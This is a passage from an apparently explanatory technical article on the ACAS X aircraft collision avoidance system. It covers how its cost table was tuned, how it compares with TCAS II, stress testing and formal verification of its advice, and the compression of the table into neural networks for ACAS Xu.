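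Other hand-written code adds costs to those from the table every second. In the version Asmar describes:

- Every advisory has an infinite cost below 900 feet. An aircraft climbing after take-off gets no advisories until it passes 1,100 feet, and the gap between the two heights stops advisories from flickering on and off.
- For ten seconds after an advisory begins, reversing or ending it costs an extra 0.05.
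- For ten seconds after an advisory ends, a new one costs an extra 0.05.
- For the first three seconds of tracking an intruder, every advisory has an infinite cost, which gives the trackers time to settle.

During those seconds, the hand-written penalty of 0.05 for an early reversal is six times the reversal cost in the table. The optimiser did not account for any of these penalties. It computed the cost of waiting as if every advisory would be available later, which is untrue for an aircraft about to descend through 900 feet. The heights are still under discussion. In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) asked 12 pilots about lowering them to 500 feet on approach and 400 on departure.

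Coordination between aircraft also relies on hand-written rules. Asmar measured their effect on 1.33 million simulated encounters between two aircraft with ACAS X, using the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. With no coordination, the risk ratio was 5.3 per cent. A basic rule, under which the aircraft with the higher transponder address must choose a direction compatible with the other's, reduced it to 0.66 per cent. Asmar then added four refinements. For example, if the aircraft with the higher address alerts first, the other must choose a direction compatible with its advisory, and an aircraft that has to give up its advisory must reverse it instead of briefly showing "clear of conflict". These refinements reduced the risk ratio to 0.19 per cent without changing the table. Building most of the same rules into the table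 gave 0.18 per cent but made the table five times larger.

Asmar also tried to do without the messages about direction, by having one aircraft look up the table from the other's point of view and take the opposite action. This guaranteed compatible advice when information was perfect, but with realistic sensor noise the risk ratio was 3.5 per cent, because the two aircraft had different estimates of their positions.

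### Nine rounds of tuning

The team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory set the costs through repeated rounds of tuning, according to Holland and colleagues. In each round, the optimiser computed a table from the current costs, and the team compared ACAS X with TCAS II on identical encounters. Analysts listed where ACAS X fell short, ranked the problems, and identified which costs affected each one. The engineers then changed those costs or added new ones, and computed another table. The team completed nine rounds in fifteen months to prepare for a flight test in August 2013.

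The team used three groups of measures. For safety, it estimated the risk ratio on millions of encounters from the US radar-based model and separately counted the NMACs that the system itself caused. For operational suitability, it replayed more than 100,000 encounters in which real aircraft had received TCAS alerts around busy US airports, and counted the alerts, especially "disruptive" ones that tell the crew to climb or descend. For acceptability to pilots, it counted events that crews find confusing, such as reversals and advisories to cross the intruder's altitude. Analysts also examined hundreds of encounters one by one, and the team tested alert timing in a flight simulator.

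The first table produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS II. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The optimiser had minimised the penalties it was given, but the penalties for repeated reversals were too low. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. They also had to decide when a reversal was justified, and accepted one only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first alert, because otherwise the first advisory should have been different.

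The first table also produced 54 per cent more altitude crossings than TCAS II. In each of the first three rounds, ACAS X issued fewer alerts overall but more instructions to climb or descend. In response, the engineers raised the general cost of an alert, which in the worked example made alerts come later. They also added a cost that grows with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. After these changes, many of the instructions to climb or descend became instructions to level off or monitor vertical speed.

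By the ninth round, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48 per cent, compared with 3.60 per cent for TCAS II. It issued 28 per cent fewer disruptive alerts, 53 per cent fewer altitude crossings and about two-thirds fewer reversals. The team had required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS II on every measure, but it strengthened its advisories 6 per cent more often. ACAS X tends to begin with a gentle advisory and strengthen it if necessary, while TCAS II often begins with a strong one and weakens it. In the recorded encounters, TCAS II weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

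Engineers kept tuning ACAS X after the flight test. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA had reached Run 12 by June 2014, the first version tuned with ADS-B data. SESAR tested Runs 11 to 15, but had to use fewer measures on the later ones because the FAA issued more sub-versions than expected. The standard appeared in 2018, and by 2022 EUROCONTROL was evaluating a first change proposal. RTCA met in November 2022 to settle the scope of a revised standard (RTCA, 2023), and again in March 2023 to consider approving it.

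### How much better than TCAS II?

The safety advantage in later tests is smaller than the one Holland and colleagues reported. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce FAA figures for a nearly final version of ACAS Xa:

| Comparison with TCAS II | Encounters | NMACs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | US radar-based model for NMACs, recorded encounters for alerts | −59% | −50% or −59% (the paper gives both) |
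| FAA, 2018, in Lee and colleagues | 6 million from the US model for NMACs, 293,000 recorded encounters for alerts | −20% | −52% |
| FAA, 2018, in Lee and colleagues | 100,000 with geometries like the Überlingen collision | −54% | – |
| SESAR, 2019 | European models, all aircraft with ACAS Xa | −16% | −90% for aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart |
| EUROCONTROL, 2022 | European model, equivalent to 30 billion flight hours | −16% to −24% | about −60% |

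The first two rows use the same US model for safety, but the reduction in NMACs fell from 59 to 20 per cent. Changes to the costs between 2013 and 2018 may explain part of this, as may different assumptions about pilots and about which aircraft have the system. About a fifth is the better estimate for the standardised version, because three separate tests roughly agree on it. Alerts fell by much more, and they fell in every test.

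SESAR also sent the FAA a list of concerns, including that ACAS Xa gives no preventive advisory when two level aircraft cross 500 feet apart. Holland and colleagues had presented the same behaviour as a success. Such encounters caused about half of all recorded TCAS alerts in the United States, so the engineers had tuned ACAS X not to alert in them. Controllers outside the United States rarely use this separation.

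Another concern was that ACAS Xa could reverse its advice three times in one encounter, six years after engineers had put an infinite penalty on repeated reversals. SESAR also found more altitude crossings than with TCAS II, although crossings had halved in the FAA's recorded US encounters. SESAR concluded that the benefits of ACAS Xa depend more on crews following its advice faithfully. EUROCONTROL's later simulations give some reassurance on this point, since the reduction in NMACs rose to about 47 per cent when one of the two pilots ignored the RA. In those simulations, TCAS II did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

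### Searching for rare collisions

In the FAA's 2018 figures, about one in 5,700 encounters from the US model ended in an NMAC with ACAS Xa, although the model generates encounters that are already dangerous. Random simulation can measure that rate, but nearly all its encounters end safely, so it shows little about how the system fails. Engineers can see more failures by generating more near misses and giving each one less weight in the result, as Asmar did.

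Lee and colleagues went further and trained an adversary. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, controls the random events in the simulation. Here these were the pilots' own manoeuvres, such as an unexpected turn or climb. The reward for a simulated encounter is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ + (R if there is an NMAC, otherwise −d)

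where pₜ is the probability of the manoeuvres at step t, R is a bonus for reaching an NMAC, and d is the distance at closest approach. The −d term draws the search towards near misses before it has found any collision. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so once the search finds a collision it looks for a likelier one. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences of events and spends more simulations on the branches that have scored well. It needs no access to the inside of ACAS X, which the FAA supplied as compiled software.

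The researchers ran the search on 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 rounds for each. They assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always followed a resolution advisory after a fixed delay. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 encounters, while random simulation found none in the same computing time. The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the search was designed to find the worst plausible behaviour. Nor did the search prove that the other 82 encounters are safe.

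In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. An aircraft told to climb because it was above the intruder was below it by the time the climb began, and the advice was reversed too late. Other failures involved fast turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres, or a pilot who first moved against the advice and then complied. Lee and colleagues judged most of these very unlikely in practice. Engineers could make ACAS X alert earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but crews would then receive more needless alerts, so designers responding to the search results face the same trade-off as when they set costs.

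With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of these arose from the coordination rules, which work between pairs of aircraft. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In the failures, all three received conflicting messages and were told to follow the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affects TCAS II, and were working on it.

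The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS II side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths to an NMAC with ACAS X but not TCAS II, and 39 with TCAS II but not ACAS X. Several of the ACAS X failures involved an aircraft climbing or descending at more than 4,000 feet per minute. ACAS X avoids needless alerts partly by waiting longer before it alerts, and at that vertical speed the aircraft could not level off in time. SESAR found the same weakness by a different method. Above about 13,500 feet, ACAS Xa was 1 per cent worse than TCAS II against unequipped intruders, because of head-on encounters in which the intruder crossed the ownship's level at more than 4,000 feet per minute.

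### Costs in place of rules

The optimiser substantially changed the engineers' work. Nobody wrote the advice for any of the 15 million states or designed the delay near equal altitude. Engineers controlled most of the advice indirectly, through the cost function and models, but they still wrote rules for coordination, low altitude and the timing of changes.

The main argument for this arrangement is that the priorities are easier to see and to change. Anyone can see in Asmar's list that the penalty for a reversal is about an eightieth of the penalty for an NMAC, and argue that it should be higher. In TCAS II, such a priority is spread across many rules. The reversal logic of version 7.0 rested on assumptions and "engineering judgment", according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), and engineers had to reconsider it after experience in service.

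Changes should also be easier to check. Castle pointed out that the 300 standard test cases for TCAS II never covered every path through its code. Changing the costs in ACAS X leaves its code unchanged, so manufacturers can rerun their existing tests, although the safety and operational studies have to be repeated. Holland and colleagues contrast the nine tables they produced in fifteen months with the nearly six years that a few changes to TCAS II had taken. That comparison overstates the advantage of ACAS X, because the six years included validating a finished standard, and the first revision of the ACAS Xa standard came up for approval more than four years after the original.

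Castle also listed the loss of a step-by-step description of the logic as a disadvantage. Although the costs are easy to read, their consequences are hard to predict. Engineers learned only through simulation that their first table could reverse its advice ten times in 21 seconds.

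## What has been proved about the table's advice?

No proof can show that ACAS X never fails, because if two aircraft are head-on at the same altitude and one second apart, no advice will separate them. FAA-funded researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory therefore asked a narrower question: for which positions and speeds does a given advisory guarantee that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) will occur? In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out the answer from the equations of motion, without using the table, and then checked whether the table's advice agreed with it.

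Separating these two steps made the problem manageable. The table has about 29 million cells between its grid points, too many for existing software to prove anything about aircraft flying through them. The safe regions are short formulas that use symbols for the speeds, accelerations and delays, so the team could prove them once and compare them with each new version of the table.

### Where an advisory is safe

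The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- Seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed.
- The intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed, and it is the only intruder.
- The equipment knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly.
- The pilot begins to comply within a fixed delay, accelerates at a quarter of gravity (g) or more until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical rate, and then stays at or beyond that rate.

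The last assumption lets the pilot climb faster than advised, so the guarantee has to cover infinitely many flight paths. For a climb advisory, only the lowest path needs to be checked, in which the pilot does the minimum the advisory requires. If the intruder passes safely below that path, it also passes safely below all the others.

On the lowest path, the height gained t seconds after the pilot responds is

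vt + ½at² until the aircraft reaches the advised rate V, and Vt − (V − v)²/2a after that

where v is the vertical rate at the start and a is the acceleration. Take an aircraft in level flight that receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A quarter of g is about 8 feet per second squared, so the aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach the advised rate and gains 39 feet in that time. It then gains 25 feet every second. A gain of 100 feet takes 5.6 seconds, or 10.6 seconds if the pilot takes five seconds to respond.

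If an intruder is approaching head-on in level flight at the same altitude, the ownship must be 100 feet above it by the time they are 500 feet apart horizontally, so a climb advisory has to come at least 10.6 seconds before then. At a closing speed of 600 knots, the aircraft are still 1.8 nautical miles apart at that moment. The equipment updates its advice once a second, so "clear of conflict" (COC) is acceptable only if a climb or descent will still work one second later. In this example, the last safe moment for COC is 11.6 seconds before the aircraft are 500 feet apart.

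The example assumes that the ownship stays level while its pilot reacts. The theorem for delayed responses is stricter because it allows for the ownship accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay, up to a chosen limit. With a limit of half of g, the ownship could lose 200 feet in five seconds and be descending at 4,800 feet per minute when the pilot responds. By the same formula, it would then need about 45 seconds from the advisory to get 100 feet above the intruder, which is longer than the 40 seconds the prototype table in ATC-371 covers. The researchers acknowledged that such a pilot may be unrealistic, and in later work they tried limits from almost zero to half of g.

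### What the theorem prover checked

The researchers described the encounter as a hybrid system, a program that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. On each pass through the program's loop, the equipment either keeps its current advisory or switches to any other whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move according to differential equations for any length of time. The theorem is that if the intruder starts inside the safe region of the first advisory, an NMAC never occurs, however many times the loop runs.

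KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, checked the proof and the equivalence of two versions of each safe region. One version refers to every future moment of the flight, which makes it convenient for proofs. The other is a set of inequalities about the present state, which a computer can evaluate billions of times. A further proof extends the result from head-on encounters to aircraft meeting at any angle. Relative to the ownship, the intruder moves along a straight line, and only the part of that line within 500 feet of the ownship matters.

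This is a closed-loop property, but it applies to any equipment that respects the safe regions, and whether ACAS X does so has to be checked separately. The researchers proved that advice inside the regions prevents an NMAC, but not that advice outside them leads to one.

### Advice that can still be corrected

ACAS X designers told the researchers that this criterion was too strict for a system that often starts gently and strengthens its advice later. For example, suppose two level aircraft are at the same altitude, 20 seconds from a collision. "Do not climb" allows the ownship to stay level, so it is not safe if the pilot follows it forever. But there is plenty of time to strengthen the advice, because a descent at 2,500 feet per minute gives 100 feet of separation in 7.3 seconds. This assumes a three-second delay and an acceleration of a third of g, the values that the model uses for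 strengthened advisories.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore added a weaker criterion. An advisory is "safe" if following it without any later change prevents an NMAC. It is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can make it so. Advice that is not safeable may take the aircraft to a point where no later advisory can guarantee that it avoids an NMAC.

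To test whether a climb advisory is safeable, the researchers calculate the lowest and highest paths that the ownship could follow until a second advisory takes effect. This requires both lower and upper limits on how hard the pilot climbs. The advisory passes if the strongest further climb would avoid the intruder from the lowest path, or if the strongest descent would avoid it from the highest. The same maneuver has to work for every path in between. The real equipment has an easier task, because it can measure which path the ownship took before it selects the second advisory.

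### Comparing the regions with the tables

The first comparison used Run 12 of the ACAS Xa tables, from July 2014. It covered 4.46 million head-on states with no earlier advisory, and assumed that pilots respond at once. The table's advice fell outside the safe regions in 44,306 states, about 1 per cent. In 32,782 of those, a different advisory would have been safe. In the other 11,524, no advisory would have been.

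In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues then checked every grid point of Run 13. Each of the horizontal table's 698,819 points can occur with any of 928,125 combinations of altitude, vertical rates and previous advisory, which gives about 649 billion states. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the criterion and another advisory passed it.

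| Table | Criterion | Pilot response | States checked | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12 | Safe | Immediate | 4.46 million | 32,782 (0.7%) |
| Run 13 | Safe | Immediate | 649 billion | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |
| Run 13 | Safe | After 3 seconds | 649 billion | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| Run 13 | Safeable | 16 combinations of delay and acceleration | 649 billion | 32 million to 899 million (0.005% to 0.14%) |

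The other 97.7 per cent of states in the third row are not necessarily safe. They include states in which no advisory passes, and the 2016 article reports 10 to 13 billion of those. According to the article, its check of the "safe" criterion covered only the roughly 196 billion states with COC as the previous advisory. It found about 15 billion counterexamples, which would be nearly 8 per cent of the states checked.

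Every grid point counts equally in these percentages, even if aircraft almost never reach it, so the percentages are not failure rates in flight. A lower count also doesn't always mean a safer system, because slower pilot responses make more states hopeless, and hopeless states don't count as counterexamples.

In one counterexample, the intruder is 600 feet above the ownship and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the ownship climbs at 1,980 feet per minute. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second. If neither changes course, they cross in altitude after ten seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and the ownship is 560 feet above the intruder at closest approach. But the table advises "do not climb". The ownship levels off after gaining another 68 feet, the intruder keeps descending, and the two aircraft pass with about 32 feet between them. The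 ACAS X team had already found this behaviour in simulation and was correcting it.

In a similar encounter, both aircraft have vertical rates of 3,000 feet per minute, and "do not climb" again turns a safe crossing into an NMAC. The researchers inspected the table and found that a major cause was its inaccurate estimate of the time to closest approach, so the developers began improving that estimate. No choice of penalties would have removed this defect, because it was in the system's information.

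The counterexamples to the "safeable" criterion are more worrying, because correcting the advice later may not help. In one, the ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the intruder is 300 feet above it, descending at 3,000. The table advises the ownship to maintain its descent. The strongest descent available is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder catches up, and the two aircraft stay within 500 feet horizontally for seven seconds. A reversal to a climb would come too late if the pilot begins to follow it only after seven seconds. "Do not descend" or "climb" would have been safeable initially.

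The researchers ran many of the "safe" counterexamples through the full ACAS X system, which resolved many of them with later advisories. They also turned "safeable" counterexamples into short encounters and gave them to the designers for tuning and robustness tests.

The comparison covers only the tables, not the costs that hand-written code adds in flight, such as those for coordination and low altitude. It also leaves out states between grid points, where the equipment interpolates the costs. Suppose advisory A costs 0 at one grid point and 1 at the next, B costs 1 and 0, and C costs 0.4 at both. Halfway between the points, A and B cost 0.5 and C costs 0.4, so the equipment issues C, although C was not the best choice at either point. Checking every grid point therefore tests the table very thoroughly, but does not prove that the result holds in every state the equipment will encounter.

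### When the intruder manoeuvres

Real intruders do not always fly straight, and many of the failures that adaptive stress testing found involved sudden climbs or turns. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The ownship wins if it has a strategy that avoids an NMAC whatever the intruder does within set limits. The ownship must choose its acceleration without knowing the intruder's, because ACAS X tracks only position and velocity. The intruder can change its acceleration any number of times.

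If the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to c, the winning strategy is to add c to the usual response. An ownship that would have accelerated upwards at a quarter of g now accelerates at a quarter of g plus c. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards as hard as it can, the ownship's upward acceleration relative to it is a quarter of g. The original safe regions remain valid because they use relative height and speed. The ownship must be able to out-accelerate the intruder by that quarter of g, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

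Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a version in which the intruder can vary the closing speed by turning or changing its own speed, but cannot turn around and chase the ownship. The advice must work for every closing speed from zero to a set maximum, so fewer states qualify as safe. Their most complete model covers "safeable" advice against an intruder that manoeuvres vertically but not horizontally. Its proof has 2,782 steps and takes 23 minutes to check, compared with 163 steps and 18 seconds for the simplest model.

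The game result covers more intruder behavior than the earlier work, but it gives a weaker guarantee for the pilot. In the earlier work, every way of complying with a safe advisory avoided an NMAC. The game theorem guarantees only that the pilot has some way of avoiding one. A pilot who hears "climb" does not know the intruder's limit c and may not respond hard enough.

The winning strategy can also be hard to fly. Once the ownship is separating fast enough, it must keep accelerating at c in case the intruder is doing the same. If c is an eighth of g, this adds 4,800 feet per minute to the climb rate in 20 seconds, almost twice the strongest climb that ACAS X can advise. The model limits the ownship's acceleration but not its climb rate. The theorem therefore shows what an ideal ownship could do, but not how often the ACAS X tables give advice that meets the new conditions, which would require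 a further comparison.

### Probabilities for every state

Proofs of this kind do not distinguish a likely collision from a very unlikely one. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of a specified event starting from each state of a model. They lacked access to the current version of ACAS X, so they rebuilt the ATC-371 prototype from its published description, with pilots who respond after a random delay.

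The probability of an NMAC was 6.9 in 10,000 from the worst starting state, 40 seconds before closest approach. If the pilot always responded at once, the worst-case probability fell to 2.3 in 100 million. Almost all the NMACs in the model therefore came from pilots who responded late or not at all. In the most likely NMAC with a pilot who responded at once, the intruder began to climb, then reversed that change just as the ownship started to descend.

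von Essen and Giannakopoulou also looked for states in which the equipment gives no advice although the probability of an NMAC exceeds 10 per cent. From any starting state, the chance of reaching such a situation was at most 0.3 per cent. But if two aircraft were already in level flight within 100 feet of each other vertically, with less than about 12 seconds to go, it was certain to arise.

Another search found "split" advisories, in which the equipment issues an alert, cancels it and then alerts again. In one encounter, it advised a climb for two seconds, switched to COC for a second, and then advised a descent. This may be because, in ATC-371, a reversal carries the same penalty as a new alert and each second of COC earns a small reward, so cancelling the climb before advising a descent has a slightly lower net penalty than reversing directly. Engineers later added a penalty for issuing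 a new advisory soon after the last one, which removes this incentive.

The probabilities are exact for the model's grid but approximate for continuous flight. Averaged over a set of dangerous starting states, the probability of an NMAC was 4.9 in 10,000 on a grid twice as fine as the original and 2.9 in 10,000 on the finest grid tried. Simulation without a grid gave about 2.5 in 10,000. In this test the coarser grids overestimated the danger, but nothing guarantees that they always will. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) presents a related method that also finds the most likely sequence of states leading to an event.

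### Why an optimal policy can fail the proof

The optimiser minimises an average cost, while the safety proof must cover every case its assumptions permit. Suppose waiting carries a 0.5 per cent chance of an NMAC and an alert would remove that risk. With the prototype's costs, the optimal choice is still to wait, because the cost of the alert is twice the expected cost of waiting. That choice fails the proof if even one permitted flight path leads to an NMAC that another advisory would have prevented. The table can therefore produce counterexamples even when the optimiser has worked correctly.

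An experiment by von Essen and Giannakopoulou shows this trade. They recomputed the table on finer grids without changing the costs, and expected fewer NMACs. The new tables had a lower total cost because they alerted less often, but they led to significantly more NMACs. When they also searched for new costs, a table on a grid twice as fine had 14 per cent fewer NMACs than the original at almost the same alert rate.

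The optimiser and the proof also rest on different assumptions about how aircraft move. In the optimiser's model the intruder's vertical speed changes at random, while in the proof by Jeannin and colleagues it is constant. They note that an aircraft climbing or descending steeply may be more likely to level off than to continue. Advice that leads to an NMAC if both aircraft fly straight may therefore be the better choice on average. A counterexample can reveal a defect, as the timing error did, but it can also result from a deliberate trade-off or an unrealistic assumption in the proof, so engineers have to examine each one.

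In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues were talking with the developers about three ways to combine the table with the safe regions. The optimiser could give a prohibitive penalty to advice outside the regions, but this alone would not settle what happens between grid points. A separate monitor could check each advisory in flight and replace any that failed, which gives the strongest guarantee but adds a component to the equipment. The code that already adds penalties in flight could also penalise advice outside the regions. All three would probably bring back some of the alerts that the optimiser had avoided, especially under the strict "safe" criterion, which the designers had found too restrictive.

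## How was the table turned into neural networks?

The horizontal table for ACAS Xu was too large for the computers that aircraft carry. Engineers could not split it in two as they had for ACAS Xa, because turns alter horizontal motion, so it has to cover the whole geometry of an encounter at once. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list its seven variables, with ranges from the training of the neural networks that later replaced it:

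| Variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −180 to 180 degrees |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −180 to 180 degrees |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ) | 0 to 100 |
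| Previous advisory | Five possibilities |

The five advisories are COC, a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second. (In the vertical tables, τ counted down to closest horizontal approach instead.)

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the optimiser's output took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the costs vary smoothly reduced it by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million states, with five costs each, still needed over 2 GB. Modern memory chips can hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted a version for existing equipment. They estimated that anything under 120 MB would fit. Ordinary file compression would not help, because the equipment would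 have to unpack the whole table into memory before using it.

Memory is still a problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) puts the requirement at 4 GiB or more, while the latest versions of one GE Aerospace flight management computer have 512 MB.

### Folding the table or fitting a formula

In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried two ways of shrinking the 2 GB table. The first, which they called origami compression, removes redundancy. They cut the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisory. In each, they subtracted the lowest cost over all values of τ and stored it separately. Many of the remainders were then nearly identical, especially after they mirrored left turns onto right turns, so one table could replace several. A tolerance setting controlled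 how similar two tables had to be before the program merged them.

The second method replaces the table with a formula whose parameters take up much less space. Julian and colleagues tried linear regression in the 2018 paper, but it was too inaccurate, with a typical error about as large as the spread of the costs. Decision trees, which sort states by a series of yes-or-no tests, were more accurate, but those under 100 MB gave different advice from the table in over 6 per cent of states.

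A neural network is a more flexible formula that passes its inputs through layers of many simple units. In a ReLU network, each unit in the middle ("hidden") layers adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. If the result is positive, the unit outputs it; otherwise, it outputs zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the costs in the table.

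The 2016 network had seven inputs, six hidden layers and five outputs, one for the cost of each advisory. Its 600,000 weights and constants take up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. The aim was to reproduce a known set of numbers, so the researchers tested the network on the same table they had used to train it. Developers normally hold back some data to test whether a network can handle new cases.

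They then compared the table and its replacements on 1.5 million simulated encounters:

| Version | Size | States where the best advisory changed | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | over 2 GB | – | 1.55 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, lowest tolerance | 813 MB | 0.34% | 1.55 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, highest tolerance | 173 MB | 11.6% | 1.55 | 62.6% | 1.18% |
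| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.27 | 53.1% | 0.69% |

Even the smallest origami table exceeds the 120 MB target, and it alerts more often than the original. The network is far smaller and had fewer NMACs than the table it approximates. Julian and colleagues attribute the reduction in NMACs to smoothing. ACAS Xu uses the costs at the nearest grid point, so the boundaries between the table's advisories are jagged, while the network's are smooth. In one encounter, the network advised a left turn slightly earlier than the table did, and the ownship passed safely in front of the intruder. With the table, the ownship turned too late to pass in front, reversed its turn to try to pass behind, and had an NMAC.

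This result is weaker than it seems because most of the simulated encounters were near misses. The researchers warned that earlier alerts often come with more unnecessary ones, and that the drop in alerts might not hold in ordinary traffic.

### Why the order of the costs matters most

The usual way to train a network on numerical data is to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its outputs and the correct values. For ACAS Xu, this produced a network that estimated the costs accurately but gave poor advice. In many states the two best advisories have almost the same cost, so a tiny error can change which one ranks first, and the aircraft then turns when it should fly straight, or turns the wrong way.

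Suppose the table gives COC a cost of 1.00 and a weak left turn a cost of 1.05. One network outputs 1.04 and 1.01, and another outputs 0.96 and 1.09. Every output is wrong by 0.04, so both networks have the same mean squared error. But the first advises a turn, while the second gives the same advice as the table.

Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, a measure of error that penalises mistakes more heavily if they could change the advice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a formula for a later version. Rewritten for costs and five advisories, with e as the error in one output, the loss is:

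- e² if the best advisory's cost is too low or another advisory's cost is too high, since neither error can change the advice
- 40 × (e² + |e|) if another advisory's cost is too low
- 160 × (e² + |e|) if the best advisory's cost is too high

The last penalty is four times the one before it because each state has one best advisory and four others. In the example, the first network's loss on these two outputs is 8.32 and the second's is 0.0032, so training pushes strongly towards the second. In the 2016 tests, the asymmetric loss raised agreement with the table from 72–74 per cent to 90–94 per cent in states where the table advises a turn.

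The researchers trained the network to output costs, rather than only the best advisory, because the equipment uses the costs to average over uncertain positions and to handle several intruders. The asymmetric loss is a compromise between approximating the costs and preserving the best advisory, and it does not protect the order of the other advisories. The 2016 network changed the best advisory in 2 per cent of states, but it changed the top two or their order in 24 per cent.

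### Forty-five small networks

The single large network was too slow. Each evaluation took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the equipment might need hundreds of evaluations a second, because it processes several possible states for each of up to 30 intruders. Julian and colleagues tried removing the least important connections, but the errors had doubled by the time 60 per cent were gone.

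They then divided the table by previous advisory and τ. Five previous advisories and nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds) give 45 parts, and they trained a separate network on each. Only one network runs for any given state. For example, if the previous advisory was a strong right turn and τ is 5 seconds, the equipment uses the network for that pair. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and outputs the costs of the five advisories.

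The networks in the 2018 paper have six hidden layers of 45 units. The set that researchers use most often has six hidden layers of 50 units, and *Reluplex* (2017) made it a test case for verification. Each network in this set has 5 × 50 weights and 50 constants in its first layer, 50 × 50 weights and 50 constants in each of the next five layers, and 50 × 5 weights and 5 constants in its output layer, for a total of 13,305 numbers, or 53 KB. The 45 networks together hold about 600,000 numbers, the same as the single large network, so dividing the table saved time but no memory.

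The first array of small networks performed worse than the table. This comparison used 10 million encounters and a newer table, which the researchers had changed to reduce split advisories:

| Version | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.47 | 67% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.85 | 57% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After removing a jump in the costs | 1.56 | 61% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
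| After also training with in-flight costs | 1.45 | 65% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

One source of error was a sudden jump in the table. If the ownship is already turning to avoid an intruder, and the two aircraft would still pass within 4,000 feet if both flew straight, the table adds a penalty to COC so that the alert does not end too early. At the edge of this region, the cost of COC jumps from about zero to 15 or more. A ReLU network is a continuous function, so it cannot reproduce the jump exactly, and trying to fit it also made the network less accurate elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the equipment calculate it in flight from a short formula.

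The other cause was the asymmetric loss. Like ACAS Xa, ACAS Xu adds further costs in flight, for example to keep a strong turn from ending too soon. The loss had led the networks to exaggerate the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so these added costs often failed to change the advisory when they should have. Julian and colleagues fixed this by including the in-flight costs when determining the best advisory for the loss.

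The final array had 1 per cent fewer NMACs than the table, which is probably too small a difference to count as an improvement, and about 16 per cent more reversals. In these simulations, the networks performed about as well as the table and ran slightly faster, in a thousandth of the space. The first attempt had 25 per cent more NMACs than the table even though plots of its advice looked much like the table's, so similar plots are not enough to show that a network performs as well.

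### Errors in a table and errors in a network

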